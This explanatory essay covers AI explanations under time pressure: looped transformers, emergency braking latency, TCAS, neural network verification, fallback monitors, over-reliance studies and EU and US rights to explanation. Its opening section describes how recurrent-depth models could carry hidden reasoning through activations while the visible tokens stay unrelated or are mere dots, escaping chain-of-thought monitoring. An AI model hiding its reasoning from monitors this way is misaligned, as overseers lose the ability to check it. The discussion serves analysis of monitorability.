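A model can also save time by doing more work between tokens. In a design called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, the model passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes each token. Using 20 layers four times does 80 layers' worth of work in sequence. If that lets the model write 100 tokens instead of 500, it could answer sooner, provided the extra loops don't take up the time saved. The reader would have a fifth as much text, and the missing steps would exist only as activations.

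Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used looping for part of GPT-6 Astra, and that AI safety experts were worried about losing the ability to monitor the model's reasoning. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI replied that the number of sequential hidden steps was not substantially larger than in GPT-4, an earlier model. Adding layers to an ordinary model also lets it do more hidden work between tokens.

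Limiting the number of loops per token may not limit the hidden reasoning over a whole answer. In an ordinary model, each layer can read only what earlier tokens produced at lower layers, so a result from the top layer must be written as a token before the first layer can use it. Some looped designs let the first loop for a new token read activations from the last loop of an earlier one. A long calculation could then continue from token to token through the activations, even if the written tokens were unrelated to it or were just rows of dots. Lanham and colleagues found that dots didn't help their 2023 model, but that model had no such loops.

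## Decisions that must be made in seconds or less

A written chain of thought delays a decision by seconds, and reading it takes longer still. Some decisions don't leave that much time. If a person has to read an explanation and approve the decision before a machine acts, five steps must fit before the deadline:

sensing + deciding + explaining + reading + acting ≤ time available

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a stopped lorry comes into view 60 metres ahead. Without braking, the car would hit the lorry in 2 seconds. If it can slow by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 56 metres to stop, so it must start braking within the first 4 metres. That leaves about an eighth of a second for everything that has to happen before braking.

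A computer could produce an explanation in that time, since FastSHAP took 2.4 milliseconds per picture, but a person could not read it that quickly. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. At that speed, 20 words take 5 seconds, in which the car would travel 150 metres on a clear road. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words per minute, so even a fast reader would need 4 seconds. A spoken explanation would take longer, because people read aloud at about 183 words per minute. These times also exclude looking at the screen and deciding what to do.

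So braking would come too late if a person had to approve it, and an explanation that nobody reads in time can't influence the decision. Michael would prefer machines to propose decisions with explanations and let people vet them before the machine acts, but he admits that this isn't always possible. When there is no time for explaining and reading, designers have to find some other reason to trust the machine.

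### Emergency braking

The main requirement for a braking system is that its computation always finishes quickly. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) presents an industry benchmark that times the neural networks used in cars. The table applies four of its reference times to the car and the lorry, assuming that the brakes come on as soon as the network finishes.

| Network | Time | Distance covered | Result |
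|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-tiny, which locates objects using six cameras | 0.10 s | 3 m | Stops just in time |
| SSD, which finds objects in one high-resolution image | 0.59 s | 18 m | Hits the lorry at 15 m/s |
| UniAD, which handles the whole driving task | 0.61 s | 18 m | Hits the lorry at 15 m/s |
| DeepLabv3+, which labels every pixel of a high-resolution image | 1.73 s | 52 m | Hits the lorry at 28 m/s |

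These times are for the benchmark's own versions, run on a data-centre graphics processor, and chip makers compete to beat them. Shojaei and colleagues say SSD and DeepLabv3+ are 10 to 100 times too slow for real-time driving at this resolution.

Each of these times is a 99.9% tail latency, meaning that 99.9% of runs finish at least that fast. An average would hide occasional slow runs, any of which could matter. At 15 images per second, however, a slower run still occurs about every 67 seconds. Shojaei and colleagues chose 99.9% partly because a stricter measure would need many more runs, and a test would take weeks instead of about a day. They require only 90% for a language model that answers passengers' questions.

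The benchmark also requires each system to keep at least 99% or 99.9% of the reference network's accuracy on the driving tasks. A carmaker therefore learns that a chip is fast and about as accurate as the reference network, but not why a network reported an obstacle. UniAD has separate stages for perceiving, predicting and planning, so engineers can at least see which stage went wrong.

### Instructions without reasons in the cockpit

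Pilots have a little more time to avoid a collision. Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio. It estimates the time to their closest approach by dividing the distance by the closing speed. Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have 25 seconds. Between 15 and 35 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude, TCAS instructs the pilots to climb, descend or level off.

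Under the US aviation regulator's guidance, *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (FAA, 2024), pilots must respond to an instruction from the collision avoidance system (TCAS) within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if it strengthens or reverses an earlier instruction. A voice calls out "Climb, climb" without giving a reason, since a 20-word reason would take up the whole 5 seconds. The guidance calls for an "instinctive, immediate reaction" and warns that pilots may be unable to judge in real time whether the threat is valid. They may disregard an instruction if following it would endanger the flight, or if they are certain they can see the aircraft that triggered it and stay clear of it.

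TCAS usually warns pilots 10 to 15 seconds before an instruction by calling out "Traffic, traffic" and highlighting the other aircraft on a display, so they can look for it. When the instruction comes, they know which aircraft it concerns, but not why they should climb rather than descend.

Part of the reason may be that when both aircraft have TCAS, the two units agree by radio that one will go up and the other down, so a pilot who second-guesses the instruction can defeat it. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb. The other crew were descending as their own TCAS had instructed. The FAA's booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* notes that pilots also went against the TCAS instruction in a near miss over Japan the year before.

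Even very short instructions can be misunderstood. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant that pilots should climb or descend less steeply, but some did the opposite. In the current version, the instruction is "Level off, level off".

Pilots have evidence about how well the system works overall, rather than reasons for each instruction. The booklet reports a safety study which found that TCAS would reduce near collisions by more than 90%, although it would also cause a few. That is a good reason to obey in general, but it doesn't show that any particular instruction is right.

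A newer system, ACAS Xa, gives pilots almost the same spoken instructions as the older one, but the reasons behind them are harder to put into words. An instructor can explain the older system's time and altitude thresholds in a sentence or two. ACAS Xa combines a table of penalties, computed in advance, with onboard calculations that allow for uncertain positions and for what the other pilot might do.

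### Proving in advance what a network will do

ACAS Xu, a related system for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. It describes an encounter with seven numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. For each combination of these numbers, a table scores five options, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The options are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to either side.

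The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained neural networks to approximate such a table, which reduced the storage by a factor of 1,000. In simulations, the networks also made the system safer and more efficient. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine time values. Each network has five inputs and 300 units of the same kind as A and B in the braking network. Together, the 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

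A network also gives scores for the values between the table's entries, so engineers can't check it entry by entry. Certification had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a dangerous mistake could still occur in an encounter that wasn't simulated. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote a program, Reluplex, that can prove statements about every input in a range.

The two-unit braking network shows how such a proof works. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the car always brakes when the radar return is at least 0.9 and the closing speed is at least 0.8, whatever the camera reads. In that range, unit A is never below 0.9 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.4, and unit B is never below 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. Neither unit's total is ever negative, so the network is just a sum:

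A + B = 2 × radar + camera + speed − 1.5

Its lowest value is 1.8 + 0 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 1.1, which is above the braking threshold of 1. The statement is therefore true for every input in the range, including those nobody has tried. If the engineer lowers the radar limit to 0.8, the minimum falls to 0.9 and the proof fails. The counterexample is a radar return of 0.8, a camera reading of 0 and a closing speed of 0.8.

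If a unit's total could be either positive or negative within the range, the program might have to treat those as two cases. With 300 such units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by searching for a counterexample with values that temporarily break the units' rules, then repairing the values one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that Reluplex often had to split only about 10% of the units.

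They tested ten properties. The table shows seven of them, with total times for all the networks involved.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
| Never "clear of conflict" when it is straight ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| Always "strong right" when it is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
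| Always "clear of conflict" when it is far enough away | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit when it is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no result for 4 | 110 hours |
| Never a strong turn when the separation in height is large | 1 | No result | Timed out |
| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the separation in height is large and the last advice was "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

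The counterexample confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The program found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks, but these turned out to be acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The property itself was wrong, so the usefulness of a proof also depends on people choosing the right property to prove.

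The proved statements are also narrower than they sound. The first covers aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart, approaching almost head-on, each flying at 960 feet per second or more, so they would pass or collide within a second. The proof shows that the network will advise a turn, but not that the turn will be in the right direction. It also assumes that the sensor readings are correct. Katz and colleagues add that their program rounds numbers as it calculates, so its results aren't fully guaranteed.

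Within those limits, a proved property is a true statement about the network that people can read before the aircraft takes off. It meets Leue and colleagues' requirement that an explanation be provably correct. But it describes a whole class of decisions, so an investigator can't use it to find out why the network chose a strong left turn in a particular encounter.

Verification has improved since 2017. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest between seven programs. The ACAS Xu networks are still among the tasks. The time limits for all the problems in one set may total at most six hours, whereas Reluplex took 110 hours on one of the properties above. The comparison is rough, because the hardware differs and the problems may too. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, passes ranges of values through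 the network on a graphics processor and splits them into cases when they are too wide to determine whether the property holds. It also works on the larger designs used for images and text.

Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. One difficulty is stating what to prove. ACAS Xu receives distances and angles, so "straight ahead" is a range of numbers, but nobody can write down the range of pixel values that covers every picture of a pedestrian. A typical task for image networks is to prove that the network still recognises a given picture if every pixel changes slightly. This is useful but far from proving that a car will brake for pedestrians.

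### Limits and fallback controllers

If engineers can't prove enough about a program in advance, they can check each of its decisions as it runs. Automated trading programs place orders in thousandths of a second or less, so people couldn't approve each one. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that requires brokers to check orders automatically against limits, such as those on size, price and credit, before the orders reach the market. If a program places an order to sell 50,000 shares when its limit is 10,000, the check blocks it. The exact reason for the block is available immediately, but it doesn't explain why the program placed the order.

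Orders can also cause harm together even if each stays within its limits. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share indexes fell 5 to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. An automatic five-second pause in the futures market helped to stop the fall by giving buyers time to return. Almost five months later, staff of two US regulators published an explanation centred on a program that sold futures worth $4.1 billion at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader in London with placing fake orders that they said had also contributed to the crash.

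An exchange can stop the clock in this way, but a moving car can't. The nearest equivalent is to hand control to something simpler. In a design known as the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the machine while a monitor checks that a simple backup controller could still keep it safe. If a neural network controls the car's speed and the monitor checks ten times a second, the distance to the obstacle must be at least

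speed × 0.1 + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

At 30 metres per second, that is 3 + 56.25 = 59.25 metres. The first term is the distance the car travels before the next check. The network stays in control with 61 metres left, but the backup controller applies the brakes with 59 metres left.

Engineers then have to prove that the monitor and the backup controller are safe, which is much easier than proving that the network is. The distance left and the distance needed fully explain the handover, but they don't explain why the network let the car get so close. The monitor also relies on sensors, so it won't intervene if they miss the lorry. A cautious monitor will sometimes brake when the network could have steered safely round the obstacle.

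TCAS is a similar backup for air traffic control. It works independently of controllers, and its instructions take precedence over theirs. A stall warning takes precedence over TCAS. Because the FAA set this order in advance, pilots don't have to weigh one set of reasons against another during an emergency.

### When there is a minute

Air defence crews sometimes have longer to decide. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both of its crew. A British military inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It also found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were based on missiles from around the world and were broader than the threat from Iraq required. The jet had also failed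 to answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. Ten days later, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that its operators were trained to trust the software. The board recommended more human oversight.

A person can read more than 200 words in a minute, so there is time to give a reason here. The ten words "Descending fast towards the battery, no reply to identification request" take about two and a half seconds to read. The crew can see from them which evidence to question, which they can't from the label "anti-radiation missile". A friendly jet coming in to land might also be descending, and its identification equipment might have failed. The crew might still have fired, since people under time pressure don't always make good use of explanations.

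### Records for a later explanation

When there is no time to explain a decision as it is made, an investigator may still be able to explain it later, depending on what the machine saved. For ACAS Xu, seven saved numbers per decision are enough if the investigator also has the networks' weights. The investigator can then rerun the calculation and change one number at a time to see what would have altered the advice.

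A camera-based system needs far more storage. The six images that BEVFormer-tiny processes at a time contain about 6.5 megabytes of uncompressed colour data, so 30 seconds at 15 sets of images per second would need nearly 3 gigabytes. The network also uses information from earlier images, so the recording has to begin some time before the decision. The investigator also needs the version of the network that was running at the time, because an updated one might give a different result.

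The event recorders in ordinary cars save much less, mainly speed and pedal use in the last seconds before a crash. They can show when a car braked, but not what its network detected in the camera images.

Explanations that come after an event can make later decisions safer. The near miss over Japan and the collision at Überlingen led engineers to change when TCAS can reverse an instruction. According to the FAA booklet, the new standard dates from June 2008, six years after Überlingen. Pilots flying under US instrument rules must report any encounter in which they had to follow TCAS to avoid a substantial risk of collision, so investigators can study cases where nobody was hurt.

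Michael warns that people may be too willing to accept an explanation given after a decision. In his example, software crops a black girl out of a class photograph, then explains that the picture was for the yearbook of a boys-only school. Someone judging this explanation may accept it partly because rejecting it means admitting that a biased decision has already been made. A carmaker investigating a crash by one of its own cars would have an even stronger motive. If the inputs and the network have been saved, outside investigators can rerun the decision and test the company's explanation.

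## How people use explanations when time is short

Some decisions give a person a few seconds or minutes to take in an explanation and act on it, unlike emergency braking, which leaves no time to read one, or a crash investigation, which may allow months. Researchers who study these decisions measure how much people trust the system, how quickly they decide, how often they are right, and whether they notice the AI's mistakes. An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others. Researchers call it over-reliance when people follow wrong AI advice, and usually measure it as the share of bad recommendations that people accept.

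### Announcements in automated cars

In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) put 64 people in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Just before it braked, the car announced what it was about to do ("The car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), both, or nothing. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason, and drove better with it. Those who heard both drove most safely, but the longer message made them feel worse.

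The reason, "Obstacle ahead," may have helped because it showed drivers where to look, whereas they would have felt the braking anyway. It was also short, taking about two-thirds of a second at the usual speed of reading aloud, compared with two seconds for a six-word message that mentions both the braking and the reason.

In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) had 32 people each try a simulated automated car under four conditions: no explanation, an explanation before the car acted, an explanation afterwards, and an explanation followed by the chance to approve or refuse the action. People trusted and liked the car more when it explained before acting, but their anxiety and mental workload didn't differ. These measures all concern how people felt about the car, so the experiment doesn't show that early explanations make anyone safer. An early explanation is also possible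 only if the car's action is determined early, which is realistic for a planned lane change but not when a lorry suddenly comes into view.

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) gave 232 people simulated rides in which some of the car's explanations contained errors. The car drove identically either way, but people who heard faulty explanations rated its driving ability lower and felt less comfortable relying on it. The effect was stronger when the potential harm was greater. Passengers therefore judged the driving partly by the explanation, so a car that drives badly but explains itself well might gain their trust.

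### Advice with a timer running

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues gave 316 people 20 minutes to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules, and the best medicine accounted for the most symptoms. An AI recommended a medicine and gave a one-line reason, such as "low blood pressure", which people could check against the rules. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20%.

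Some people saw the advice with the puzzle. Others had to give their own answer first and could then change it. Some people in each group had a 60-second timer for each alien. Choosing an inferior medicine scored half a point.

| | Accuracy | Time per alien | Bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no timer | 66% | 86 s | |
| No AI, timer | 51% | 44 s | |
| Advice at once, no timer | 77% | 76 s | 41% |
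| Advice at once, timer | 74% | 41 s | 59% |
| Own answer first, no timer | 79% | 79 s | 36% |
| Own answer first, timer | 76% | 55 s | 44% |

The timer made people without an AI much less accurate. People who saw the AI's advice at once worked almost twice as fast with the timer and lost only three points of accuracy, but they accepted far more of the bad advice. Following the AI saved them time and kept their accuracy up because it was usually right. Average accuracy can stay nearly the same while people get worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

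Showing the advice at once was also faster. At the speeds in the table, a person with the timer running would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes if shown the advice at once, and about 22 if they had to answer first. Seeing the advice at once would raise their score from about 17 points to 22, but they would also accept about seven bad recommendations instead of four. Which approach is better depends on how much harm a bad prescription does.

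The measure of over-reliance is imperfect because "bad advice" includes medicines that were correct but inferior, and some people would have chosen the same medicine without any advice. Part of the rise from 41% to 59% may therefore be ordinary mistakes made in a hurry. Everyone who got a recommendation also got an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

People who accepted a lot of bad advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten as well. On hard puzzles with the timer running, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy from 55% to 70% for the half who relied on the AI more, but hardly changed it for the other half. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that a system could learn which kind of person it is helping and slow down only those who need it. The analysis was exploratory, so its results need a separate test.

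An even quicker form of help is to signal that a decision deserves attention, without recommending anything. In a chess study described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do*, expert players got over 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from such a signal alone. Weaker players got less from it and often needed more explicit help. The warning "Obstacle ahead" may work similarly, since most drivers already know how to respond.

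### When hurry makes people follow the AI less

*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) seems to contradict the result with the aliens. In spatial reasoning and counting tasks, participants gave an answer and then saw the AI's suggestion. The researchers separately varied the time for the first answer and the time to consider the suggestion. People with more time to consider the suggestion were more likely to follow it. The effect of the time for the first answer depended on the task.

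Whether people see the AI's answer before or after giving their own probably explains much of the conflict. Psychologists have found that people start from the first answer they encounter and adjust it, and that they stop adjusting sooner when they are in a hurry. Hurried people therefore stay close to whichever answer comes first, the AI's or their own. Cao and colleagues found that people generally kept their own first answers. The alien experiment fits this only partly. People who answered before seeing the AI's advice also accepted somewhat more bad advice with the timer running, but the timer put pressure on their first answer too.

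A person with no time to consider the AI's suggestions will reject good ones as well as bad ones, so following the AI less is not the same as catching its mistakes. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether the AI was right or wrong.

Recording their findings before seeing the advice didn't slow the radiologists, but under a time limit, people treating aliens took 14 seconds longer when they answered first. The time limit may explain this difference. Without it, answering first took them only three seconds longer, perhaps because people who saw the advice at once still worked through the rules. Under time pressure, they could save time by skipping that work.

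The length of the time limit can also affect whether help is useful or harmful. In a news article for the University of Chicago, Fu describes an experiment there in which people wrote an argumentative essay from a set of documents. Those with 10 minutes wrote better essays if they could use a language model from the start. Those with 30 minutes did better if they had no language model or got it only for the last third. The experiment tested access to an AI rather than explanations.

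### Experts in a hurry

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what share of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate to help them. In both sessions, a timer ran for half of the images. The experts averaged 0.49 without the timer and 0.55 with it on an index of how closely they followed the AI.

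The researchers expected time pressure to worsen confirmation bias, which here means being more willing to accept the AI's estimate when it agrees with one's own earlier mistake. The experts did show this bias, but it was weaker under time pressure. They relied on the AI more when hurried, but their reliance depended less on whether the AI agreed with them.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which is also about pathology, uses a common measure of reliance called the weight of advice:

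weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60%, and the expert settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. This weight was higher under time pressure. Time pressure sharply reduced the experts' performance without the AI and reduced it less with the AI, so the AI seems to make up for some of the harm. However, when experts followed wrong advice, time pressure hurt their performance more than it did in general.

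Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested explanations in the review of risky transactions, loans and medical cases. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. Participants saw a model's risk score for each case and decided whether the case was a risk. Usually the screen also showed a bar chart of the four inputs with the largest Shapley values, and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". The researchers used amortized explainers to compute the values quickly, and compared eight versions that differed in what they substituted for a withheld input.

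None of the eight versions reliably made people more accurate than no explanation did. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, and chance could account for all of these differences. But for the version at 1.19, a true value from about 0.8 to 1.7 would fit the data, so a useful improvement is still possible. Explanations didn't save time either, as the median decision took 0 to 16% longer, depending on the version.

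Explanations did make people more confident. With the version that had the largest effect, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times as high as without an explanation. If people felt strongly confident in half of their decisions without an explanation, they would feel that way in about 61% with this version. They weren't right more often, so the extra confidence was unjustified.

The version that concentrated the scores on the fewest inputs was one of the most confusing to participants, and people were generally less confident when the scores were concentrated this way. This is a problem for designers who hope to save reading time by showing only the main reasons. The professional analysts decided about 12% faster than the other participants in a typical case but were no more accurate, although five analysts are too few to say much about expertise.

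Oliveira e Silva and colleagues timed the decisions but don't report setting a deadline, so their results don't show how time pressure changes the effect of an explanation. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) varied time limits, payments and the kind of explanation in a task about spotting fake reviews. Some combinations improved people's use of the AI's advice and others made it worse, so time pressure may not change the effect of explanations in any one way.

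### Catching the AI's mistakes

One reason to show explanations is that they might reveal a faulty model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased; one predicted heart failure whenever the patient was obese. Some clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

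Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how much this changed.

| | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps made up for only about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost to the biased models, and even that gain could be due to chance. A clinician who looked carefully could have seen that the model was using the wrong part of the image. Lack of time is probably not the main reason so few noticed, since this was an online survey with no emergency deadline. Adding a deadline seems unlikely to help.

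People may also read explanations mainly to support what they already think. Rosbach and colleagues describe an earlier study of decisions to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19. Participants used the AI's explanations to justify their first decisions, but didn't change those decisions when the explanations contradicted them.

Doctors' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them. In *Quantifying the Impact of AI Recommendations with Explanations on Prescription Decision Making* (2023), Nagendran and colleagues studied 86 intensive care doctors choosing drug doses. An AI's suggestion changed the doses they prescribed, but adding an explanation didn't increase its influence. There was no relationship between how useful the doctors said the explanations were and how much the explanations affected their decisions.

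Making people think before they see an AI's advice reduces over-reliance, though they dislike it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people online choose which ingredient of a meal to replace to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait for the advice, or click to ask for it. These requirements reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Waiting and deciding first can also take extra time, so they are hardest to use under a deadline, when over-reliance is most likely.

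The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance when the AI was the better of the two and improve it when the person was. Whether the AI explained its output made no reliable difference.

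The alien experiment is a partial exception. The AI alone would have scored 70%, and people using it scored 74% to 76% with the timer running. The half who were less prone to over-reliance did significantly better than both the AI alone and people working without it, probably in part because they could check the AI's explanation quickly. If the explanation was that an alien had low blood pressure, they could find the rule on the screen and see whether it applied. By contrast, a clinician can see that a heat map highlights part of the lung, but not whether the model interpreted that part correctly. It may therefore matter more that an explanation is easy to check than that it is quick to read.

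### Laboratory deadlines and real ones

The deadlines in these experiments are mild. When the 60 seconds for an alien ran out, the timer turned red and counted below zero, but people could still answer. They earned $7, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each group. A pilot responding to a collision warning, or a driver whose car is about to brake, has far less time, so we can learn little about them from a one-minute puzzle. The results may apply better to a doctor in a busy emergency department, who has many patients to see and no fixed time limit for each.

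Unlike someone solving a puzzle online, an emergency doctor has years of training, can often ask a colleague, and may have to interrupt one case to deal with another. She can also recognise patterns that aren't on the screen, which could make her better than an online participant at spotting bad advice. But the clinicians who followed the biased models had medical training too.

AIs in experiments make mistakes much more often than most organisations would accept in practice. The AI in the alien doctor experiment gave bad advice 40% of the time, so people saw a bad recommendation every two or three puzzles and had good reason to check. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a person will see about 100 recommendations for each mistake. Checking will then seem like a waste of time in almost every case, and people may stop. Over-reliance could therefore be worse in practice than in the laboratory,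 although mistakes would be rarer.

Time pressure can also change how people work after it ends. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched a timer on and off between five-minute shifts. The timer didn't significantly increase over-reliance on advice that people saw immediately, but the shifts without a timer were a poor comparison because people who had already worked with the timer kept up much the same fast pace after it disappeared. The researchers therefore gave each person only one condition in the larger experiment. Someone who works under pressure all day may rush through an explanation even when there is time to check it.

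## When an explanation is owed, and whether it is needed

The people in these experiments used an AI's advice to make decisions, but laws about explanations mostly protect the person affected by a decision. That person may hear of the decision only afterwards and has longer to read an explanation, but may need to rely on it in a complaint or in court.

### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people subject to a significant automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency gave her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting". This information suggested her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

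The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't just send a formula or a description of every step. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complicated. If the company thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

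The words "actually applied" in effect mean that an explanation must be faithful, and faithful explanations are often long. The CJEU suggested that, to keep them short, a court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation).

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 600, and an applicant with €4,000 of card debt scores 580. The lender reruns its model with the debt at €2,500 and the score rises to 605, so it can truthfully tell him that this change would have been enough. Now suppose the lender instead trains a decision tree to imitate the model, and takes from the tree the reason "income below €30,000". The applicant finds a job that pays €31,000, but his score from the model rises only to 584 and the lender refuses him again. The tree's reason did not describe the procedure the lender applied.

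SHAP scores would also be a poor basis for this kind of statement, since Bilodeau and colleagues found that the scores were hardly better than guessing at predicting the effect of changing an input. A single counterfactual may not be enough either, because the CJEU also wants people to be able to understand which of their data the company used.

Companies normally have a month to answer a request under the GDPR, so even Kernel SHAP is fast enough. But the lender needs to have kept the applicant's data and the version of the model that scored him.

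The right to an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but the CJEU interprets this broadly. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under a 2023 judgment, a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A credit agency therefore can't avoid the duty to explain by arguing that the other company made the final choice.

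In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons. "Card balances too high compared with credit limits" could qualify, but "your score was too low" does not. The official interpretation also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, which is close to the European standard.

### The EU AI Act after the Omnibus

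The EU AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires their developers to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system while it is in use, which includes interpreting its output, overriding that output and stopping the system.

Article 86 gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit assessment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, but it doesn't have to be fully automated. If a bank employee considers a score alongside other evidence, the decision may fall outside the GDPR rule, but the bank could still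 owe an explanation under Article 86. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

CERRE criticised the draft Act for requiring explanations of the system as a whole but not of individual decisions. The consumer organisation BEUC writes in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it successfully called for Article 86, and that the explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

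In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, postponed Articles 13 and 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need approval under certain EU safety laws. The legislators' reasons for the postponement included delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

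Article 86 is in a different chapter, under "Remedies", as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, and the Omnibus didn't postpone that chapter. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that provisions without a date of their own still apply from 2 August 2026. The right to an explanation has therefore formally applied since then, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

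It is unclear what this means for someone refused a bank loan today. The bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators chose not to change Article 86's date. But the amended Article 111 seems to favour the bank. If a high-risk system was already in use before the high-risk rules begin, the Act applies to its operator only if the system's design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would exempt the bank from Article 86 as well.

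A developer that lawfully sells one copy of a credit model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. This exemption could last for years, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

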